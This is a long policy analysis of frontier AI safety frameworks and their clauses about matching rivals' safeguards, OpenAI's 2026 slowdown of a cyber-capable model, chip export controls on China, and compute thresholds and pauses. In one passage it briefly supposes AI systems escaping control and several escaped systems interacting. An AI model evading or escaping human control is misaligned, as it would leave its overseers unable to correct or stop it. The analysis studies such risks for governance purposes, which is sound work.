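OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, it must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

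Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still said that some measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development without citing rivals. It could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended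 for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI attributed its restraint to Astra's abilities and a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also said it would revise its framework, but not whether the clause about rivals would stay. Astra was publicly available by December, so the restraint only delayed its release.

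### When would weaker safeguards leave the total unchanged?

The competitor clauses rest on the plausible idea that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company's safeguards may not stop them. Williams and colleagues argue that this applies to misuse only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

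Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack. A rival's model gives each a 10% chance of success, while yours, equally capable but better protected, gives 4%. If everyone uses the rival's model, an average of 10 succeed regardless of your safeguards. But suppose 40 of them use yours instead, because they don't know how dangerous the rival's model is or find it too hard to run. On average, 6 of the other 60 and 1.6 of the 40 succeed, for a total of 7.6. If you lower your safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 10. If all 100 can then combine the two models' strengths and reach a 12% success rate, it rises to 12.

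Accident risks, by contrast, can add up across companies. A chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms its own users, so a second company that drops its safeguards exposes more people even if the first company's product is just as bad. The risk of losing control of an AI system can also grow with each new system, as in the 1% row of the first table. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might interact and become harder to control together.

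A company would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while unsure whether the model had passed the company's own threshold. Anthropic would know less about a competitor's model, especially since companies keep some safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure may also lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

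### How recklessness can become the baseline

If every company takes its rivals' behaviour as given, weak safeguards can persist even though no company prefers them. Suppose attackers always use whichever of three companies' models has the weakest safeguards, and the risk is 1% if all three have strong safeguards and 5% if any has weak ones. Once all three have weak safeguards, no company can reduce the risk by strengthening only its own. Each can truthfully report that its marginal contribution to the risk is zero, even though their weak safeguards together raise it by four percentage points.

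The opposite situation, in which all three companies have strong safeguards, can also last, because no company can point to a careless rival and any that weakened its own safeguards would raise the risk by four points. A rule of matching competitors can therefore sustain either outcome, and which one occurs depends heavily on where the companies start. Under Anthropic's old approach, strong safeguards would have remained until a company weakened its own. If every company copied the new approach, each could wait for the others to improve. The safeguards that Anthropic maintains unconditionally limit how much can be delayed this way, and its commitment to copy cheap improvements gives other companies a way to raise the standard.

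Companies can also weaken strong safeguards by mistake if they underestimate their rivals' safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival prevents this only if OpenAI can measure the rival's protection accurately. Suppose two companies start with safeguards that score 100. They take turns adjusting, and each underestimates the other's score by 20% and then sets its own 5% above the estimate. The first company estimates its rival's score at 80 and lowers its own to 84. The second estimates that 84 as 67 and drops to 71. After four such moves, one company is at about 50, although each believed at every step that it was the more careful.

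Courts have faced similar problems in dividing responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Avoiding any single mine would not have prevented his illness, but some courts would still hold each mine liable. Dividing liability, like dividing credit by Shapley value, doesn't measure how much a single company's restraint would reduce the risk.

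### Should a company promise to pause?

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, thinks promising to pause even if rivals carry on would do more harm than good. He expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced stricter biological safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at that point might look alarmist and lose investors and recruits to its competitors.

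He also argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. If the company could be forced to stop because a model had crossed a threshold, its staff would be under great pressure to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and credits the old policy with making Anthropic develop much better defences against jailbreaking.

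Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which it would be right for a company to pause alone, but he doubts that anyone can specify them in advance. He also thinks a company near the front of a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down.

His argument about distorted judgment is persuasive, but the distortion remains under the new policy. Anthropic still has a reason to rate the risk low, since a high rating would bring extra disclosure and embarrassment. His doubt that any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy has also looked weaker since August. Astra may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But two weeks is a short pause, and OpenAI's own research environment had just failed.

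Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to support it. They considered three options for Anthropic: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception that applies when rivals are careless, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last, partly because using the exception would reward the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

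They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public in a way that a report won't. They also argue that if companies can't solve the problem separately, as Anthropic reasons, then Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds them all.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to excusing risks because others are taking them. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering an equally careless laboratory elsewhere wouldn't make the first one acceptable. The arithmetic supports him even if only marginal risk counts, because closing one laboratory would cut the combined monthly risk from 1.99% to 1%, a reduction of almost the full 1% that it poses.

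A commenter replied that people build advanced AI because they think their involvement improves the chance of a good outcome, not because they think their marginal risk is small. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, whatever individuals believe. Under the commenter's argument, a company like Anthropic still faces a harder test, because its involvement has to lower the total risk. If three developers each pose a 1% risk, the presence of one reduces the total only if the other two would have exceeded 1.5% each without it.

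Anthropic claims several benefits that could lower the total risk, including safety methods that others adopt and advice to governments. But its presence can also make rivals more dangerous. According to thezvi, the August report acknowledges that others train their models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their research and invest more when they see what is possible. In February, Anthropic called this acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". A baseline without Anthropic has to leave out both the safety methods and the acceleration.

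Krueger and Karnofsky both doubt that the race is always a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does. Krueger argues that if a single project is dangerous enough, no developer would want to go ahead, even alone. Each would stop if it were sure the others would too, which is known as a stag hunt. Karnofsky thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Both could be right about different companies. A developer that puts the risk at 80% may need only reassurance that others will stop, while one that puts it at 1% may stop only if the law requires it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down, which suggests that at least some of the leaders would welcome reassurance.

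### Did other companies follow Anthropic?

If one company's restraint makes others more careful, it can lower the total risk by more than the first table implies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI published one before the end of 2023, but Google DeepMind's came in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

The order of publication doesn't show what would have happened without Anthropic. Karnofsky and METR were developing and promoting the idea in 2023, and might have persuaded another company to go first. Governments were also paying more attention to AI risk that year. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the deadline companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul. Anthropic probably led some companies to publish earlier and influenced the design of their frameworks,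 but it can't claim the full value of every framework that followed.

The clauses about competitors spread in a similar way. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon referred to tools available from competitors or elsewhere in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the other companies' frameworks because of the timing would also have to blame it for their clauses. But each company had its own commercial reasons to want such a clause, so Anthropic's influence may have been small here too.

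Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing risk reports in return. To estimate that effect, an analyst would need to know which changes companies had planned before February 2026. Internal drafts and interviews with the people who wrote the frameworks would be better evidence than the dates of the changes.

### How long does restraint withhold a capability?

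A company that withholds a model, or releases it with strong safeguards, keeps the model's dangerous abilities from the public only until someone else offers them without safeguards. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough upper limit on how long that lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. OpenAI expects advanced cyber capabilities to spread beyond the leading American developers before long.

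A delay of a few months can be valuable if people use it to prepare. Suppose unprotected access to a capability adds 0.1 percentage points of risk each month until software companies have repaired the weaknesses it exploits, which takes a year. Without restraint, the added risk is 1.2 points. Withholding the capability for three months while repairs proceed removes 0.3 points, and withholding it for seven removes 0.7. If nobody makes repairs during the delay, the risk only starts later.

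Anthropic's decision not to release a model it calls Model 2 shows how short the delay might be. On the company's own capabilities index, Model 2 was about a month of normal progress ahead of its predecessor, Mythos 5, though thezvi suspects this understates the difference. If Mythos 5 was level with the best public models, open-weight developers would match Model 2 in about four months by Raschka's measure, or in seven to eight months on cyber tasks by Epoch's.

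The delay could be longer, because developers of open-weight models learn partly from the outputs of released models and can't do this with a model that stays private. It could also be much shorter, because Anthropic still uses Model 2 internally and its security measures are not designed to stop the most capable states. If one of those states stole the model, it would have the capability at once.

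## How much did chip export controls slow Chinese AI?

The United States tries to slow Chinese AI by restricting exports to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. The controls have very probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Their effect on China's best models is smaller and harder to estimate. Whether the controls have reduced or increased the number of AI chips China makes for itself depends on the baseline.

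According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the US first targeted chipmaking tools. In 2018 it started urging the Netherlands not to sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits on a chip and cost over $100 million each. In October 2022 the US banned exports to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020, and restricted more chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar rules for tools. In December 2024 the US added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that leading AI chips need, to its controls.

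### Two worlds without the controls

SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had allowed the sale. AI Frontiers expects that SMIC would then have bought many more, received public money from Beijing, and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. China's main memory maker, CXMT, would also have made better HBM. Western chipmakers might have invested less, fearing that SMIC would drive down their profits.

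Measured against that world, the controls did enormous damage to Chinese chipmaking. But owning the machines doesn't guarantee success. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips, although Samsung and Intel can buy the same equipment. If SMIC had only a one-in-three chance of becoming a major producer, the expected loss of output is a third of what it would be if SMIC were certain to succeed.

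Without the controls, China might have kept buying American chips and had less reason to make its own. Before the controls, 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue came from China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. If China had kept buying American chips, Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, would have had fewer customers, and the chipmaker SMIC would have had fewer orders. In that case, the controls would have increased China's own chip production while reducing its total supply of computing power.

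The choice between these worlds depends partly on which controls an analyst wants to assess. The US and the Netherlands began keeping EUV machines out of China three years before the ban on AI chips. An analyst assessing the chip ban alone should therefore assume that SMIC has no EUV machines in either world, and can't credit the ban with keeping SMIC small. Assessing all the controls together requires a baseline in which SMIC could buy the machines and Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips.

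| Outcome | Effect of the controls if SMIC would have become a leading producer | Effect if China would have kept buying American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip output | Much lower | Probably higher |
| China's total computing power | Much lower | Lower, unless Beijing would have limited imports anyway |
| Quality of the best Chinese models | Lower, perhaps by more than today's gap | Probably slightly lower |
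| Ability to serve users | Lower | Lower |

### What Huawei can make

In December 2025 McGuire estimated the total processing power of Huawei's chips by multiplying the number it might make by the power of each. Even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei's output came to about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate of finished chips that McGuire cited. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei did make about that many. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022). It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents, which would put Huawei's output at a little under 4% of Nvidia's.

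Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia even without the controls, so the gap between them, which McGuire treats as evidence that the controls are working, does not by itself show the controls' effect. The reasons for the gap are better evidence. Without EUV machines, SMIC's best mass-production process fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. HBM is an even tighter limit on Huawei's output for now, because CXMT is only beginning to make it in quantity.

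The rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been slow to take full effect. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before it came into force, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. A comparison of Huawei's output just before and just after the rule would have shown little change. If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

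Counting chips instead of computing power can mislead. China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, five times the number that the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make in 2025. But Nvidia had weakened those chips to comply with export controls. According to McGuire, Nvidia's H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip legally available to China before the H200. A million H20s thus have less processing power than 170,000 H200s.

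### Models and users

Chinese developers have built strong models despite the shortage. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) adds that the Chinese company Zhipu used only domestic chips for GLM-5, and compares the model's coding abilities with those of Anthropic's coding tools.

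There is also evidence that the shortage has delayed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and had never been money. DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. This evidence doesn't show how long the delay was, because nobody knows how good DeepSeek's models would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

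Serving a model to millions of people takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage can limit how many people use even an excellent model. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek restricted outside developers' access to it, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calculates that 100,000 H200 chips could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month.

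Press reports in 2025 suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies. If so, some of China's chip shortage came from poor management. AI Frontiers says the controls may have contributed to the waste by persuading state companies that AI chips were politically important, though it considers the evidence weak.

### Chips that got through anyway

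Smuggled chips count towards China's supply only in the scenario with export controls, because without controls Chinese buyers could get the same chips openly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged had been diverted or had gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers in China sold banned chips and how many each sold, which gave 700,000.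 The least certain input is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI based this share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and used a range of 10% to 80%.

Legal imports and domestic production had given China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and smuggling increased that stock by roughly half. If China would have had 4 million without the controls, then the controls reduced its stock by about 2.1 million. An analyst who ignored smuggling would put the reduction at 2.8 million.

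Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for H20 exports to China, and the *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips in the next three months. The H20 rule therefore reduced China's supply by less than the legal sales it stopped.

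Some of Huawei's output depends on similar leaks. TSMC made nearly three million chip components for it in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, and a shell company obtained many of them on Huawei's behalf. An analyst who counts the resulting chips as Chinese production will overestimate what SMIC can do. But SMIC has also made progress of its own. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Huawei released a phone in 2023 with an SMIC processor far more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) explains that SMIC and Huawei are adapting an older type of lithography machine, which the 2022 rules did not adequately cover.

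Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which the rules generally allowed until recently. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence to supply data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It is too early to know how much this will reduce renting.

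### Did the controls strengthen China's own industry?

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls promoted self-reliance by forcing Chinese businesses to find workarounds. Epoch AI describes how this could become self-reinforcing. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips run more of their work on Huawei's, find faults in the software and help Huawei fix them, which makes its next chips more attractive. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

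FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that China began its drive for self-sufficiency before the controls took shape. So a baseline without controls should still include a growing Chinese chip industry, and Huawei's output can't all be a side effect of American policy. It's still unclear how fast the industry would have grown without the controls, since a government can pursue a long-standing plan much harder after losing access to foreign suppliers.

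The history of other industries doesn't settle the question either. Chinese companies became leading producers of solar panels and electric cars, and the carmakers did so partly by hiring people Tesla had trained. This suggests that China doesn't need export controls to build a strong industry. But CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against using such anecdotes to decide when controls work or what would have happened without them.

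The Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, argues that selling China more American chips would hardly slow Huawei. It says Beijing will probably create demand for Chinese chips by keeping foreign ones out of critical infrastructure, and that export controls on chipmaking tools limit how many Huawei can make. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, because a company that already sells every chip it can make gains little from extra customers. However, higher prices and more feedback could help it expand later.

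Huawei's market share is weak evidence of how much the controls slowed Chinese AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power after official sales of the H20 paused. Nvidia's sales had fallen, so Huawei would have taken the lead even if its own output had stayed the same.

### The 2026 rule on H200 chips

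In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. A rule that followed in January 2026 provides for case-by-case licences and limits exports of each chip to half the volume sold for use in the US. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule would allow exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture itself in 2026.

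Applicants must also certify that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers. Whether they would depends on where the chips come from. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and IFP found little public evidence that American buyers wanted them at current prices. Exporting those chips would increase China's computing power without reducing America's. But IFP would count a sale as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chips at the Chinese price of roughly $27,000 per chip, which can't be checked without private sales data.

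Making new H200s for China would almost certainly leave fewer chips for American buyers, because H200s need the same scarce memory and factory capacity as more advanced chips. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. American customers would lose 1.7 units of processing power for each unit that China gained. This assumes that memory makers can't expand production at all. If they could make enough additional memory for half of the H200s, the loss would fall to about 0.85 units. Nvidia's behaviour supports the idea of a trade-off. When it paused H200 production in March 2026 to wait for Chinese import approvals, it reportedly used the capacity to make its next generation of chips for American customers.

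Beijing influenced the result more than the American limit did. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and an earlier report had suggested that total approvals might be fewer than 200,000. Nvidia then announced that it was no longer shipping the chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts the last quarter's sales at $2.4 billion, or about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each.

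IFP's figure of one million was an estimate of what the rule permitted, not of what China would import. If imports reach only 200,000, the rule will have added a fifth as much computing power to mainland China as that figure implies. Even this overstates the gain if some buyers would otherwise have bought smuggled chips. But Chinese companies can also use H200s outside the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay abroad, where the chips add to the company's computing power but not to mainland China's.

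McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. But when the US offered better chips, Beijing blocked most of those too, so it now seems more likely that Beijing really wants to depend less on American suppliers. This makes it harder to use a baseline in which China would have kept buying American chips without the controls. If Beijing would have limited imports anyway, the controls reduced China's chip supply by less than they seem to have. But years of American bans probably made Beijing more wary of relying on Nvidia, in which case its restrictions are partly an effect of the controls.

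### Does the verdict depend on how near powerful AI is?

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that decisions about chip controls depend largely on whether AI is about to become superintelligent. They argued that if it is, delaying China by a few years could give the US a decisive and permanent advantage. Brookings accepted this reasoning in February but drew the opposite conclusion, because it thought AI progress had "hit a wall". It argued that without superintelligence in prospect, strict controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

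Todd's review of forecasts and OpenAI's worries about Astra both count against the claim that AI progress has hit a wall. Export controls can also matter without superintelligence. IAPS points to dozens of tenders in which the Chinese military sought tools built on DeepSeek's models, and doubts that anyone could keep exported chips away from military users.

Brookings is still right that timing matters. Suppose controls initially keep 3 million H100-equivalents a year out of China, but also stimulate its chip industry so much that by the tenth year China gets 2 million more a year than it would have without them. The controls would then leave China with less computing power at the time of the decisive advances in AI if those come in the third year, but more if they come in the tenth.

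Such a reversal looks unlikely before 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The backfire argument therefore deserves little weight if one expects decisive advances within five years, but has to be taken seriously if one expects them in 2050.

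Slowing Chinese AI does not necessarily make AI safer, because a larger American lead lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the leading developers use it to take more care. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead. A chip shortage in China could remove one competitor, but the promise would still have no effect if another American company were just as close.

### Which findings survive every baseline?

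The finding that China has less computing power because of the controls holds under all but extreme assumptions. One test is to assume that, without the controls, Huawei would have made no AI chips and China would have bought 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output, or about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The assumption about Huawei is the one most favorable to the view that the controls backfired. McGuire thinks China's share of Nvidia's output before the controls was almost certainly higher than 9%.

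With the controls, Huawei supplies about 880,000 H100-equivalents of new computing power to China in 2026. Smuggling at the 2025 pace would add 480,000, and 200,000 imported H200s would bring the total to about 1.6 million. Even on these assumptions, the controls reduce China's new computing power that year by about half a million H100-equivalents. If China would otherwise have bought 20% of Nvidia's output, the reduction is 3 million.

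The switching value is a share of about 7%. If China would have bought less than that without the controls, and Huawei would have made no chips, the controls have increased China's computing power. Smaller Chinese chip designers raise the switching value somewhat, to the extent that their output also depends on the controls. The more than 3 million less powerful Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered under the existing rules also raise it, if the companies wouldn't have bought them otherwise. But Huawei would almost certainly have made some chips anyway, which lowers it. In the scenario where SMIC became a leading producer, China would have had its own chips as well as imports, so the controls have reduced its computing power even more.

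Whether export controls raised or lowered China's chip output depends on the baseline. Their effect on users depends less on the baseline, because less computing power means less capacity to serve them, though idle chips could make up some of the loss.

The controls failed to stop Chinese companies from building advanced AI, which is clear even without a baseline. The best open-weight model is Chinese and only about three months behind the best public closed models. If Chinese developers would not have taken the lead without the controls, then the controls have set back their best public model by roughly three months at most. If they would have taken the lead, the setback is larger.

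## How fast would AI advance without the policy?

Rules on AI take effect over years, so their impact depends on how fast AI would have advanced in the meantime. Progress comes partly from training models with more computing power and partly from using that power more efficiently. Researchers often multiply the two and call the result effective compute. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold.

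### Thresholds that stay put

Some laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended such limits because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, and it roughly tracks how capable the model will be. They recommended that regulators use the limits to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not which safeguards a model needs.

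A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because models need less computation to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold gain each year. The table tracks the computation needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

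| Time from now | No efficiency gains | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 years | 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold fall could take from 17 months to almost four years. Suppose that in two years 15 developers can afford 10^26 operations and 60 can afford 10^25. A law with a 10^26 threshold would then cover only a quarter of the developers able to build a capability that requires 10^26 operations today. An analyst with a static baseline, which holds the compute requirement fixed, would expect the law to cover all of them.

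Lawmakers could set a threshold low enough to keep catching this capability for five years. It would have to be 4 × 10^23 FLOP if efficiency triples each year, but could be almost eight times higher if efficiency only doubles. The lower figure is barely above what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so a law that used it would burden many harmless models from the start. Lawmakers can avoid this by revising the threshold regularly, and the AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as efficiency improves.

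But a fixed threshold can also become too strict. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can afford any given capability, and the biggest spenders can reach capabilities that nobody had before. If efficiency triples each year, in two years a run of 10^26 operations will do what takes 9 × 10^26 today. As budgets also grow, more models exceed the threshold each year, while more models with the capability it originally marked stay below it. The models that stay below it matter less if defenders have adapted by then. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in today's software is much less dangerous once people have repaired them.

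The best recent evidence on efficiency gains is not public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but Anthropic removed them from the published assessment. A legislator choosing a threshold therefore has to use older figures, although companies may now be making faster progress.

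### How much time does a pause buy?

If governments froze the computing power used for training for one year, efficiency would still triple, so effective compute would grow threefold instead of ninefold. Without the freeze, threefold growth would take half a year, so AI would lose the other half-year of progress. An advocate who claims a full year's delay is assuming that computing power is the only source of progress.

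The delay could be longer or shorter, depending on what else happens during the freeze.

| Assumption about a one-year freeze | How far behind AI is at the end |
|---|---|
| Efficiency keeps tripling | 6 months |
| Efficiency keeps tripling, and companies use stored-up chips as soon as the freeze ends | Almost nothing |
| The freeze covers experiments too, which slows efficiency gains | About 7 months |
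| AI has already raised efficiency gains to 27-fold a year, and the freeze doesn't slow them | 3 months |
| Research stops as well | 12 months |

The third row uses a simple model in which the pace of efficiency gains is proportional to the square root of the computing power available for experiments. This assumption comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which treats researchers' labour and experimental computing power as similarly important because researchers have to test their ideas.

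The fourth row is worrying for anyone relying on limits on training, because the more progress comes from better methods, the less a freeze on training runs delays it. But if AI systems are finding those methods, they need chips to run on, so a cap on a company's total computing power would slow its research much more than a cap on its largest training run.

People disagree most about the second row. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose warned that hardware would pile up during a pause and that AI would then jump ahead, leaving society less time to adapt to each advance. Paul Christiano has a similar worry about holding back useful methods. But Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for precedents in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and found no good example of a technology that had caught up with its old trend this way.

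Companies can buy AI chips to serve existing customers during a pause and switch them to training afterwards, so the stockpile can grow even if nobody is buying in anticipation of the pause ending. This is unusual, so precedents don't settle how much developers would catch up after a pause. But chipmakers would probably invest less if their largest customers couldn't train bigger models, and developers would need time to learn how to run training at a scale they had skipped. I expect partial catch-up, so that a one-year freeze on training would delay AI progress by less than six months unless it also restricted research or chip production.

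Recent proposals for an international halt take gains in training efficiency into account. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. It includes the research ban because a limit on training alone would become less effective as efficiency improved. If the limit were 10^24 operations and efficiency kept tripling every year, then after about 4.2 years a permitted model would match one trained today with 10^26 operations. If the ban halved the pace of efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, that would take about 8.4 years.

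The length of the delay depends heavily on the limits on research, which are the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily stop researchers from taking ideas to another country. The proposal also assumes that the halt will last until development is safe, which makes catch-up less of a problem than it would be after a pause with a fixed end date.

### Twice the normal pace

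Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is defined partly against a baseline of normal progress. The threshold is crossed if models could replace Anthropic's research staff, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress, which Anthropic explains as two years of normal progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean growing 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

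With computing power still tripling, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold in a year. That is three years of normal efficiency gains, so researchers would have to find improvements three times as fast. In Cotra's simple model, this takes nine times as much labour, because labour counts only by its square root. If L is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers, and computing power and efficiency normally contribute equally, the pace of progress relative to normal is

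(1 + √L) / 2

Doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only 21%, and quadrupling it speeds up progress by only 50%. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its policy because readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling productivity.

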